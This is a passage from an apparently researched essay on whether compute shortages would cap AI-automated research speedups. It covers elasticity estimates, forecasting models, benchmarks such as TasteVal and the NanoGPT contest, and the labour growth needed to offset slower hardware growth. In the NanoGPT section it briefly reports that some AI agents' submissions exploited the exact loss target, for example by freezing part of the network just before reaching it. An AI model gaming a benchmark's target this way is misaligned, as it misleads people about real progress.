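If σ is below one, ρ is negative, and economists call the inputs complements. When labour grows without limit and compute stays fixed, the labour term shrinks to zero and research effort approaches a cap of (1 − α)^(1/ρ). With equal weights, the cap is 5.7 times today's effort if ρ = −0.4 and 32 times if ρ = −0.2. As σ approaches one, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, R = L^α × C^(1 − α), which has no cap. Cotra uses this function, as do Davidson and Houlden.

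| ρ | Elasticity σ | Research effort with 10 times the labour | With 900 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2× |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4× | 4.8× | 5.7× |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8× | 10× | 32× |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0× | 17× | 1,024× |
| 0 (Cobb-Douglas) | 1 | 3.2× | 30× | No cap |

The elasticity of substitution between labour and compute makes a large difference at the 900-fold increase in labour that Davidson and Houlden assume, but only a small one at a 10-fold increase, so the gains from AI so far are little evidence of where the cap is. A lower elasticity also means that the same gains imply a larger increase in labour. Tripling research effort takes 9 times the labour in Cotra's calculation, but 22 times with ρ = −0.4.

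The weights on labour and compute matter even without a cap. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives compute a weight of about two-thirds, because AI companies spend roughly that share of their research money on it. In the Cobb-Douglas case, 900 times the labour then raises research effort less than 10-fold, compared with 30-fold under equal weights.

The cap is also proportional to experiment compute. If a company's experiment compute still grew 1.5-fold per year after a slowdown, its cap would rise at the same rate.

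### An estimate from the choices of AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from how AI companies respond to prices. Suppose compute becomes half as expensive relative to researchers. A company that wants the most research for its money will then use more compute per researcher. If it uses twice as much, the elasticity is one, and the company still divides its spending in the same proportions. If it uses six times as much, the elasticity is about 2.6. If it hardly changes the mix, the elasticity is close to zero. In symbols,

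$$\ln\frac{C}{L}=\sigma\,\ln\frac{w}{p}+\text{constant},$$

where w is the wage and p is the price of a unit of compute.

Whitfill and Wu used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They took headcounts from a business database that doesn't separate researchers from other staff, and wages from financial statements, job advertisements and salary websites. They had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio in a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024.

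The baseline version treats all research compute alike and estimates the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute at 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which would mean that researchers could easily replace compute. The "frontier experiments" version assumes that experiments have to grow with the largest models, so it uses research compute divided by training compute as the input. Its estimate is −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative elasticity makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that additional researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

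The results conflict because the two versions use different prices. One uses the price of compute, which fell sharply relative to wages. Companies bought so much more compute that it looks like a good substitute for researchers. The other uses the price of an experiment near the size of the largest models, which rose because those models grew faster than compute became cheaper. Companies paid for such experiments anyway, which suggests that researchers could not replace them.

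Neither version is convincing. Whitfill and Wu point out that adding training compute to the calculation should not have changed the result if the baseline version were right. The missing data affect the frontier version more. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of frontier experiments never changes. Once the calculation also controls for training compute, headcount is almost all it has left to explain. An elasticity near zero then means only that headcount hardly varied with relative prices at a given level of training compute.

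The assumption of a fixed ratio between experiment compute and training compute is also doubtful. An older estimate implies that experiments and other development typically took 1.2 times as much compute as the final training run, while Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI in 2024 imply about nine times as much. The two estimates use different methods, so they may not show a real change in the ratio. But Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the frontier result could be badly wrong if the ratio changed greatly.

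In an online discussion of the paper, critics also pointed out that the baseline version does not account for better algorithms, which let a company run more experiments on the same chips. The price of an experiment therefore fell faster than the price of compute. A new calculation, which assumed that algorithmic efficiency doubles every eight months, lowered the elasticity from 2.58 to 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10. With equal weights, an elasticity of 0.89 implies a cap of about 270 times today's effort, but the margin of error extends from a fivefold cap to no cap.

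Another critic pointed out that the method puts OpenAI's 2024 research compute at about $30 million, although the company reportedly spent at least $1 billion. The error would not matter if it were equally large every year, but nobody knows whether it is.

The method also assumes that companies hire people and buy chips until an extra dollar spent on either would produce the same amount of research. One critic guessed that Anthropic's research output would rise 1.5-fold if it doubled its researchers and 1.18-fold if it doubled its chips, yet Anthropic spends more on chips. If that guess is right, the company is far from the balance the method assumes, perhaps because it can't find and train good people quickly enough at any wage.

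Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive. They also doubt that anyone knows the right formula, because it depends on how much intelligence helps research and on how AI differs from people. They would like companies to run randomized trials or, more cheaply, to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

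Such a survey could show how much labour matters today, but it would be unlikely to reveal a cap on what extra labour can achieve. With equal weights on labour and compute, doubling labour raises research effort 1.41-fold in the Cobb-Douglas case and 1.38-fold with ρ = −0.4, a difference no manager could detect. With 100 times the labour, research effort rises 10-fold and 3.9-fold respectively. An experiment to detect a cap therefore needs a very large increase in labour, which is feasible only with AI workers.

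### Davidson's case for a high cap

Epoch AI cited an estimated elasticity of 0.7 for American manufacturing, or ρ of about −0.4, and argued that a bottleneck this strong would stop an acceleration driven by software alone before efficiency had improved tenfold. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson replies that economists' estimates from other industries are a poor guide to AI research. Those estimates of ρ range from about −1.2 to −0.15, which would cap software progress at between 2 and 100 times today's speed.

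The estimates typically come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, while automation could change it a thousandfold or more. They also tend to be higher over longer periods, possibly because producers eventually find methods that suit a new mix of inputs, an explanation Davidson takes from the economist Charles Jones. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might reorganize their work in days or weeks. That seems optimistic, because they would have to find out which new methods work, which may itself require experiments.

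Manufacturing data also measure the effect of having more workers, not smarter or faster-thinking ones. In a survey that Davidson cites, eight AI researchers estimated how much faster AI would progress if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. Their median answer was six times, which already exceeds the cap for ρ = −0.4, though they were guessing about a situation none of them had seen.

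Davidson gives more weight to how low a speed limit the manufacturing estimates imply. He finds it implausible that an unlimited supply of superhuman researchers would speed up software progress less than 10-fold, and somewhat implausible that the limit is below 30-fold. Such researchers could improve every part of the system, have much better ideas, test them on smaller models and stop unpromising experiments early. A washing-machine factory has no good equivalent of testing on a small model. He therefore puts ρ between −0.2 and 0.

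Davidson's value for ρ is a reasonable judgment rather than a measurement, because he starts from the speed he thinks possible and works back to the ρ that would allow it. He admits that a sceptic can accept a low limit on speed instead. The limit also falls if researchers duplicate one another's work. With Davidson and Houlden's exponent of 0.6 on research effort, a 32-fold increase in effort makes progress only 8 times as fast.

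He repeats his and Eth's earlier argument that better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. He adds that if useful experiments had to be close to the size of the largest training runs, progress should have slowed over the past decade, because those runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips. However, the leading developers also acquired a growing share of those chips, and final training runs now seem to take a smaller share of their R&D compute. The number of large experiments a leading company can run may therefore not have fallen.

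Davidson gives roughly the most weight to the argument that there are several routes to better AI, and some, such as building better tools around existing models, don't need large experiments. Progress would then not stop if one route were blocked. The argument is weaker if the routes that don't need large experiments can yield only limited gains. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed.

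In the April 2025 Forethought essay, Davidson gives a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold in less than a year without more hardware. He thought then that ρ = 0 was slightly too high, but he and Houlden used it in their forecast four months later.

### Better judgment as a substitute for chips

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) directly measures how much compute better judgment can save. The benchmark gives AI models eight open-ended research problems, such as selecting training data and fine-tuning a model. The tested model only proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second model, the same in every test, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use one H100 chip for up to 40 hours. At least two human experts attempted each problem under the same conditions, and their best attempt became the standard.

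Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as compute-efficient as the experts, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. GPT-4's figure was 0.03. In the CES formula, this kind of judgment has the same effect as more experiment compute, so it also raises the cap. If automated researchers got 2.3 times as much out of each experiment as a company's current staff, a cap of 5.7 would become 13.

More thinking may help too. Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep working between experiments until it had written at least 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. It became 1.38 times as compute-efficient but 53% more expensive to run. The confidence interval for the efficiency ratio is 0.86 to 2.18, so efficiency may not have improved.

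In principle, a researcher who can predict a result doesn't need to run the experiment. When Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, the best model closed about half the gap between a naive guess and the most accurate prediction possible. On the current trend, models would close 90% of the gap by October 2030.

These savings have not brought equally large improvements in results. Since December 2025, the compute efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months, but their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled only every 14.6 months. AI has thus become much faster at reaching results that experts can also reach, but only gradually better at surpassing them. None of the 540 submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a newly invented component.

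The problems also suit AI unusually well because each has a clear score that takes little time to compute. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four problems, the efficiency of two models roughly halved, though with so few problems the drop could be due to chance. All the experiments ran on a single chip, so the benchmark does not test whether judgment saves as much compute in experiments on large models.

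### Three imaginary companies

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* examines what would happen if researchers were slower. It compares an ordinary AI company of the near future with one that has much less labour and one that has much more, all with the same total compute.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
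| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Today's median at a leading company | Typical of a leading company that hires fast | Equal to the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total compute, in H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

AutomatedCorp's 50 years represent one calendar year of work by AI researchers who think 50 times as fast as people. The essay assumes that these researchers are varied enough that they don't all have the same ideas.

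Most people would expect SlowCorp to achieve far less in its week than NormalCorp does in its year. The essay's guess is that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp's output. If losing that much speed, staff and talent slows research tenfold, gaining as much should speed it up by a similar factor. The essay's best guess is that AutomatedCorp would work at about 20 times NormalCorp's pace. Anyone who expects little from automation has to explain why losing labour would slow research much more than an equal gain would speed it up.

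The CES formula provides one explanation. Suppose labour and compute have equal weight at NormalCorp and ρ is −0.4. Cutting labour to 1/250 then slows research 57-fold, while multiplying it by 250 speeds research up only 4.4-fold. In the Cobb-Douglas case, the slowdown and the speedup are both 16-fold. The essay compares the CES case to growing wheat with land and water, where a farm with a hundredth of its water would lose most of its harvest but a hundred times as much water would hardly increase it.

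The essay doubts that labour and compute are so finely balanced in AI research, because the compute available for it grew more than ten-million-fold in about 12 years. Suppose labour grew a thousandfold over the same period, ρ is −0.4, and the two inputs are in balance today. Then doubling the number of researchers at the start of the period would have added less than 2% to research effort, which is hard to believe. But this objection is much weaker if the second input is the number of experiments near the size of the largest models, because that number has changed far less than compute has.

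The essay also describes imaginary aliens who are 50 times slower than people and have the same chips. To them, a company like NormalCorp, working at human speed, would be the automated one, and they could also argue that faster researchers would hardly help. They would be wrong, so people should hesitate to make the same argument. A sceptic can reply that the aliens could not write code fast enough to keep their chips busy, whereas human researchers keep asking for more compute. This suggests that compute is scarcer for people than for the aliens, but it does not show how much researchers could speed up with the compute they have.

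Another objection in the discussion of the essay is that SlowCorp's imagined failure comes partly from the sudden change in its mix of researchers and chips, which exaggerates the value of labour. SlowCorp has 625,000 chips for each researcher, and nobody today knows how to use that many. If AI research had always had so few people, its methods would rely much more on automatic searches, and SlowCorp would cope better. AutomatedCorp would also inherit methods suited to a different mix, but it would have 50 years of thinking time to change them.

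The SlowCorp thought experiment is a good way to question the assumption that research already runs about as fast as its chips allow. It can't establish a 20-fold speedup, because the companies are hypothetical and the figure depends on guesses about all of them. The experiment that made Opus 5.0 think longer is a small real example of giving researchers more time between experiments, and the measured gain was modest.

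### When better algorithms also make experiments cheaper

The CES formula describes research at a single moment. To describe how discoveries accumulate, economists use a model that Charles Jones published in 1995:

$$\dot A=\theta A^{1-\beta}R^{\lambda},$$

where A is algorithmic efficiency, θ is a constant, and β and λ again measure how quickly discoveries get harder to find and how much additional research effort helps. The models are compatible, because R can itself be a CES mix of labour and compute.

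Some models leave out experiments. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* defines research effort after full automation as algorithmic efficiency multiplied by the compute that runs the AI researchers, which gives the usual threshold of 1 for the returns to research.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) includes a bottleneck from tasks that only people can do. It sets the elasticity of substitution between research tasks at 0.61, a value taken from a model of the whole economy. When AI does half of the tasks, unlimited AI labour can raise research effort to at most 5.9 times what people could do alone. When AI does 90%, the cap is about 370 times. This cap rises as AI takes over more tasks, whereas a cap due to scarce experiments would remain even if AI did all of the research. Progress eventually keeps accelerating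 in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, but the model leaves out experiment compute, so the simulations don't test whether a shortage of compute would prevent that acceleration.

When a model includes experiments, its results depend heavily on whether experiments need less compute as algorithms improve. The table gives the conditions under which progress keeps accelerating after full automation with a fixed stock of chips. Whitfill and Wu derive the conditions in the middle column.

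| Elasticity between labour and compute | If each useful experiment always needs the same compute | If it needs half the compute whenever efficiency doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | λ > β | λ > β |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | αλ > β | λ > β |
| Below 1 | β < 0 | λ > β |

If the cost of experiments stays the same and the elasticity is below one, β must be negative, which means discoveries get easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because a human staff of constant size would then also make ever faster progress. In the Cobb-Douglas case, a weight of two-thirds for compute reduces the returns to research to a third, which puts all the central estimates in *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* below the threshold of 1.

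If the compute needed for each experiment falls as fast as algorithms improve, labour and the number of experiments grow together, so the elasticity no longer affects the condition. But if experiments must involve increasingly capable models to remain useful, the company uses its efficiency gains to run more demanding experiments instead of more of them. It could avoid this for a time by keeping its models at one level of capability and training them with less and less compute.

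The truth may lie between these extremes. With Davidson and Houlden's central values, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25, progress keeps accelerating even if labour and compute are strong complements, as long as each doubling of efficiency allows at least 1.34 times as many useful experiments. They chose those values for a model with an elasticity of one, so the figure is only an illustration. Still, it suggests that progress could keep accelerating even if the compute needed per experiment falls much more slowly than algorithms improve, provided that experiments on small models still lead researchers to improvements that work in large ones.

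## Whether small experiments are enough to find better algorithms

Small experiments are so cheap that a shortage of chips would hardly affect them. In NanoGPT, a public contest, people try to train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 as fast as possible. The fastest run now takes less than a minute and a half on eight H100 chips, which costs about 40 cents at $2 per chip-hour. At the same price, a test that uses 1% of the compute of a 10²⁶ FLOP training run costs about $2.2 million, as much as five million NanoGPT runs. Automated researchers could therefore make progress with few chips if the improvements they found in tiny models also worked in large ones.

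### Predicting a large run from small ones

To judge whether an idea will work in a large model, researchers usually train a series of small models of increasing size. As compute grows, the loss tends to fall along a smooth curve,

$$L-L_0=a\,C^{-\alpha},$$

where L is the loss, C is training compute, and L₀ is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Researchers fit a and α to the small runs and extend the curve to the size they plan to train.

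If a new method lowers a and leaves α alone, it saves the same share of compute at every size, so one small comparison is enough to measure the saving. If the method raises α, its advantage grows with compute, so a test at one small size understates its value and may make it look harmful. Researchers can detect the steeper curve by comparing several sizes, but a small error in their estimate of α leads to a large error in their predictions when they extend the curve far beyond the sizes they tested.

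One well-known prediction based on small models turned out to be wrong. In 2020, Kaplan, McCandlish and others used such models to work out how developers should divide extra compute between a larger model and more training data. Their results implied that with ten times the compute, a developer should make the model about 5.4 times as large and use only 1.9 times as much data. A 2022 paper known as Chinchilla found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. Later studies traced the error partly to how small the original models were and to the fact that some of their parameters weren't counted.

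The mistake in the 2020 advice wasted little compute in training runs small enough to test it cheaply. According to a formula in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), a developer who followed the advice needed about 1.2 times as much compute as necessary for a run of 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.7 times as much at 1.3 × 10²² and about 18 times as much at 10²⁴.

Other methods help at one scale but not at another. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites a study in which filtering the training data improved small runs but harmed sufficiently large ones. Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks probably follows the opposite pattern. A model has to solve some problems before training can reinforce its successes, so a very small model may learn almost nothing from a method that works well at full size.

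### Gains that grow with compute

Gundlach and colleagues tried to measure how much past progress depended on scale. They began with ablations, in which they changed one component of a small model at a time and measured how much compute it then needed to reach the same loss. The components included the method for tracking word order and the optimizer, which is the rule for adjusting the network after each error. Most of the improvements raised training efficiency by less than a factor of two.

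The improvements made training 7.9 times as efficient when combined with the switch from the LSTM, an older network design, to the transformer, which today's language models use. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7 times, so the improvements partly overlap. Adding other papers' estimates for better data and other untested changes raises the total to about 76 times. In their 2024 paper, Ho, Besiroglu and others had estimated 22,000 times for the period from 2012 to 2023.

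Gundlach and colleagues looked for the missing gains by training LSTMs and transformers of many sizes, the largest with 29 million parameters. They found an α of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer, so the transformer's advantage roughly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. They then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a training run in 2023. The shares in the table are calculated with logarithms because the gains multiply.

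| Change | Efficiency gain at 2023 compute | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Better division of compute between model size and data | 3.7× | 16% |
| All other changes counted | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | |

For tiny models trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP, algorithmic progress over the whole period may have produced only about a 20-fold gain, less than the roughly 32-fold gain from a decade of better chips at the rate of Moore's law.

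The 3,360-fold figure is very uncertain, because it relies on extrapolating the curves to about 100,000 times the compute used in the experiments. When Gundlach and colleagues held the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed and varied the difference between the two values of α by 25%, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The two changes that depend on scale still accounted for most of the gain in every version. The paper may understate the share of the gain that depends on scale, because Gundlach and colleagues assume a constant twofold gain from "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the network works on each token. Forethought cites estimates of 7-fold and 20-fold for this design, with gains that keep growing with compute.

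Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute could slow algorithmic progress substantially. How much they would slow it depends on whether progress requires growing amounts of compute or just large amounts. If a developer had used 1.3 × 10²² FLOP per run throughout the period, the same discoveries would still have made its training 3,360 times as efficient by 2023, with most of that gain coming in one step from the transformer. After a compute slowdown, developers would still do enormous training runs, so a new method that worked best at that size would improve efficiency immediately.

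If growth in computing power slowed, developers would lose most of the efficiency gains they get from using existing methods in larger training runs. In one of the paper's examples, a developer keeps the same algorithms and enlarges its training runs every year. Measured against an LSTM, its efficiency appears to grow 63% a year, although it has discovered nothing. If compute grew 1.5-fold a year instead of about fourfold, the apparent gain would fall to about 15%. Further progress would then depend on new discoveries, and according to the paper, just two discoveries account for most of a decade's progress.

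### Algorithms that need more compute than anyone has

In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme version of this dependence. They replace the usual product of algorithmic efficiency A and training compute T with

$$\text{capability}=\min(A,T)\times T,$$

where the first factor is whichever of A and T is smaller. Suppose both start at 1 and automated researchers raise A to 100. Under the usual formula, capability rises 100-fold. Under this one it stays at 1, because T is still 1. If the company later obtains ten times as much compute, capability jumps to 10 × 10 = 100. Automation would thus give the company a stock of excellent algorithms that it could not use until it had more chips.

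Cunningham and colleagues also reply that researchers may have found methods that suit large training runs because compute was growing so fast. A company that expected several times as many chips next year had little reason to search for methods that made the most of this year's chips. It also could not have tested a method that required far more chips than existed. If compute stopped growing, researchers could search for methods that make good use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

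The reply is a good reason not to assume that the past pattern would hold if compute grew little. But it doesn't show that equally good methods for small runs exist. If the transformer's steeper curve reflects something basic about how networks learn, changing incentives won't produce the same gain at 10¹⁶ FLOP.

Forethought adds that scale-dependence could favour rapid progress after automation. Each increase in compute may make a new set of algorithms worth using, and researchers have had little time to explore the newest set. Finding these algorithms would also take less judgment, because their benefits would be easier to see in large experiments. If full automation came at the end of a long expansion of compute, automated researchers would have the largest chip stocks in history and many methods that nobody had tried at that scale. They would still need large experiments to try them,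 so the argument supports rapid progress at companies with many chips more than rapid progress through small experiments.

### Progress at a fixed small scale

GPT-2 provides a longer record of what researchers can achieve without larger models. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy put the cost of training the original GPT-2 in 2019 at about $43,000 (quoted in Willison, 2026). By January 2026 he could train a model that scored slightly higher for about $73, a 600-fold reduction. Cunningham and colleagues give a 700-fold fall in the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss.

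Better algorithms account for only part of the fall in cost. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, a follow-up to the paper by Gundlach and colleagues, estimates that the price of a chip operation fell roughly tenfold between 2019 and 2024. Dividing the 600-fold fall in cost by 10 leaves a 60-fold gain from everything else, or about 1.8-fold a year. The follow-up's own estimate is 1.6-fold a year when the data and model size stay the same, and about 2.2-fold counting better data and better use of it.

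These rates are well below the 3-fold to 10-fold a year that most estimates give for frontier models. At 1.8-fold a year, efficiency takes almost two years to triple. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* also casts doubt on rapid gains, and attributes perhaps a tenfold improvement since 2018 to better learning algorithms other than the transformer. Progress at small scale has therefore been slow, at least with human researchers.

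The NanoGPT contest makes algorithmic progress easier to track, because it keeps the chips, the data and the target loss the same and publishes every record. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors cut the training time from 45 minutes to under 2. Much of the early progress came from techniques that others had already developed. From January 2025, contributors mostly had to invent their own, and the time fell by a further 57%, which means speed roughly doubled each year.

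That later progress took little labour. METR (2026) interviewed two leading contributors and used an AI model to estimate the work behind every record. Going by its figures, people spent about 1,300 hours on the improvements since January 2025, less than one person works in a year. METR thinks it probably underestimated the effort, since the total leaves out research papers that inspired some of the ideas. Each 1% improvement took about 16 hours, and this hardly changed as the training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5, though METR doubts that this would remain true over a wider range.

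One contributor told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." The two contributors had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips for 25 records between them, or roughly $300 a record. The labour behind each record METR asked about was worth about $3,600 at $150 an hour. They spent most of their time on ideas that failed. Plentiful AI labour should help most with this kind of research, because each test is fast and cheap.

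Some of the results also work in much larger models. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, give the example of Muon, an optimizer that cut NanoGPT's training time by 21%. Developers later used it to train Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters, about 8,000 times as many as NanoGPT. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* reports that the contest's improvements brought similar gains to models with 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, though the gains were slightly greater in the smaller model. The contest's founder, Keller Jordan, expects that some of the improvements won't work in larger models.

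Muon shows that a cheap experiment can lead to a method that the best-funded developers want. How often this happens is unknown, because nobody keeps a similar public record of small-scale improvements that failed in large models. A developer would still need larger experiments to find out which small-scale improvements work in large models.

### Why easy gains may run out

METR also tested whether AI agents could continue the contest on their own. Six models started from a record of 85.56 seconds, and each could spend up to $10,000 over five days on chips and the cost of running the model itself. METR calculated each model's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which the agent and a human would achieve the same improvement. The agent does better than the human on smaller budgets and worse on larger ones.

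Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster, which gave it an expenditure horizon of $3,300. GPT-5.5 made it about 1% faster, for a horizon of $2,300. The apparent gains from two older models were random variation. The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the better models' ideas, but said they were mostly adjustments to settings. He rejected some because they exploited the exact loss target, for example by freezing part of the network just before the model reached that target.

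The exact horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human labour. If a 1% improvement takes $1,000 of labour instead of the $2,500 METR assumed, Opus 4.8's horizon falls to $120, and at $10,000 it rises to $14,400. The improvements are small regardless of this assumption. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of most agents' costs, partly because METR gave them constant access to 32 chips. Agents could probably have achieved the same for less money, but METR doubts they would have found much more.

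Cunningham and Shetty explain such results by comparing research to picking apples. A robot can pick every apple up to a certain height, quickly and cheaply, but it cannot reach the rest however long it works. In their model,

$$\text{apples remaining}=\lambda e^{-r_Hx_H-r_Ax_A}+(1-\lambda)e^{-r_Hx_H},$$

where λ is the share of apples within the agent's reach, x is spending and r is the rate at which spending finds apples. The subscripts H and A stand for humans and agents. If λ is 0.6, unlimited spending on agents finds 60% of the possible improvements and leaves 40%. Running the same agent again adds nothing. If the next model can reach 80%, it finds half of what remained, and then progress by agents stops again.

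The same kind of AI can do very well on one task and poorly on another because some tasks have more easy improvements left to find. The training program that Anthropic's models made 52 times as fast was also easy for people to speed up. The NanoGPT record had few easy improvements left after nearly two years of competition, in which AI had made some of the improvements. METR's other work on the NanoGPT contest suggests that easy improvements are still valuable. When METR (2026) classified the records by how obvious the ideas were, shallow and moderately deep ideas accounted for about 21-fold of a 31-fold speedup.

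Applied to AI research as a whole, the model predicts that efficiency will jump with each new generation of agents, then return to growing at the pace humans set. Cunningham and Shetty expect the jumps to blend together in practice, because companies release AI models often and human discoveries create new opportunities for agents. Progress could still accelerate by itself if each generation improved the next one enough. They measure agents' capability by time horizon, so each doubling of the horizon would have to improve the agents' research enough to more than double the next generation's horizon.

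The model is a better guide to partial automation than to full automation. An AI that can do everything human researchers do can reach every apple that people can, so λ is 1. It could still run out of apples, or need expensive experiments to tell which ones were good. Cunningham and Shetty think pretraining has relatively few low apples because it takes so long to learn whether a change works at scale. They expect agents to do better at improving prompts and the software around a model, where tests are cheap.

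The NanoGPT results are also out of date as a measure of what agents can reach, because METR published them in July 2026 and did not test Fable 5 or the GPT-6 models. On the more recent TasteVal benchmark, Opus 5.5 was more efficient than human experts but rarely went far beyond their results. The apple-picking model predicts this for an agent that cannot yet reach much higher than people.

### Better data instead of better algorithms

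According to Cunningham and colleagues, Beren Millidge argued in 2025 that "most algorithmic progress is data progress". He counts both the filtering of ordinary text and companies' heavy spending on material for later training, such as reinforcement learning problems, as data progress.

If Millidge is right, the prospects for automated research depend on which kind of data matters. Cunningham and colleagues think better filtering probably brings a one-time gain, because a developer can remove the bad text only once. AI could keep creating new exercises and ways to grade them, and might get better at it. But generating and testing these exercises also requires compute, so a company that improved its data this way would still depend on its chips.

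The GPT-2 record gives Millidge's claim limited support. Karpathy matched the smallest GPT-2 on one language test with less than a tenth of the text the original probably used. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* attributes much of this saving to better use of data. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on the same text many times, whereas Karpathy used more varied text and went through it once. The essay estimates that better data alone, at the same dataset size, made training only 2 to 4 times as efficient. Its author finds Millidge's view more convincing for specialised skills such as advanced mathematics.

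Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on training data, and the NanoGPT contest does not allow contributors to change it. The best evidence about small-scale progress therefore leaves out better data, which may be the largest source of improvement. The filtering study suggests that the results of small experiments on data can also mislead, because a small model benefits from seeing only the best text, while a large one may learn more from text that a filter would discard.

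### Experiments that could settle the question

In 2025, Anson Ho of Epoch AI and Parker Whitfill proposed several experiments to replace arguments based on old papers and rough averages. One would separate the effects of data from those of algorithms. Researchers could train models on each of the four combinations of old or new algorithms with old or new data, then compare the results. If most of the improvement came from data, Ho and Whitfill would think an acceleration through software alone less likely.

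Another experiment would assign different compute budgets to researchers at random and compare what they discover. Random assignment would help separate the effect of compute from that of talent, which is difficult in the historical record because the companies with the most compute also hired many of the best researchers. The improvements would need a final test on larger models. Otherwise, a team with few chips could score well by finding tricks that work only in small models, as some NanoGPT contributors did.

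Ho and Whitfill also propose testing directly how well small-scale discoveries carry over to large runs. Researchers could take 100 improvements that worked at 10¹⁸ FLOP and test each at 10²⁰, 10²² and 10²⁴. If their ranking changed at every step, a company would have to run large tests to know which improvements to keep.

Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that most researchers can't afford tests at frontier scale. At $2 per chip-hour and 25% utilization, 100 runs of 10²² FLOP each would cost about $2.2 million, which a research institute could raise. At 10²⁴ FLOP each, they would cost about $220 million, or 2.5% of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026.

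## How large a research speedup would make up for slower compute growth

When growth in training compute slows, effective compute can keep growing at its old pace only if algorithms improve faster. Suppose training compute has been growing 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency 3-fold, so effective compute, the product of the two, has been growing 13.5-fold. If growth in training compute falls to 1.5-fold, efficiency has to grow 13.5/1.5 = 9-fold a year. Since nine is three squared, researchers would have to make two years of progress at the old rate every year.

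Anthropic may already have achieved a speedup of about that size, since METR estimated that Anthropic's overall pace had doubled by October 2026. But the company was also adding chips rapidly at the time, and in a slowdown its researchers would get fewer additional chips for experiments.

### The labour needed

Suppose that experiment compute also grows only 1.5-fold a year, that r is 1, and that labour and experiments have equal weight. With r at 1, research effort has to grow as fast as efficiency, or 9-fold. Effort is the square root of labour times experiments, so

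$$\sqrt{L\times 1.5}=9,\qquad L=\frac{81}{1.5}=54.$$

Effective research labour, meaning the work of people and AI together, would have to grow 54-fold a year, doubling about every two months. Under the same assumptions, it only had to double every year before the slowdown. That yearly doubling is close to the actual growth in staff at leading companies, which Cunningham and colleagues put at 2-fold to 3-fold a year.

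A milder slowdown would be much easier to offset. The last column of the table uses Epoch AI's best guess that efficiency has grown 10-fold a year. If the same growth in staff and chips produced that much progress, r is about 2.1 and additional research achieves more.

| Yearly hardware growth after the slowdown | Labour growth needed if efficiency had grown 3-fold a year | Labour growth needed if it had grown 10-fold |
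|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 12-fold | 6-fold |
| 2-fold | 23-fold | 10-fold |
| 1.5-fold | 54-fold | 17-fold |
| None | 182-fold | 38-fold |

In the middle column, halving hardware growth multiplies the required labour growth by eight. This is because labour has to make up for both the lost training compute and the lost experiments, and it has only half the weight in research.

### Why a single jump is not enough

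A company that automates its research might multiply its labour hundreds of times, but only once, whereas slower hardware growth leaves a gap that widens every year. In the Jones model, a jump in research effort speeds up progress immediately, but the researchers then use up the easier discoveries sooner, and growth in efficiency gradually falls back to r times the growth in research effort.

The table shows the effect of such a jump over three years. Hardware grows 1.5-fold a year, labour doubles every year after the jump, and r is 1. As in the forecast by Davidson and Houlden of Forethought, the speed of progress scales with research effort raised to the power 0.6. Each figure is the total gain in efficiency since the slowdown began.

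| Time since the slowdown | Gain needed to keep the old pace | No jump in labour | 10-fold jump | 900-fold jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 9× | 2.6× | 4.8× | 26× |
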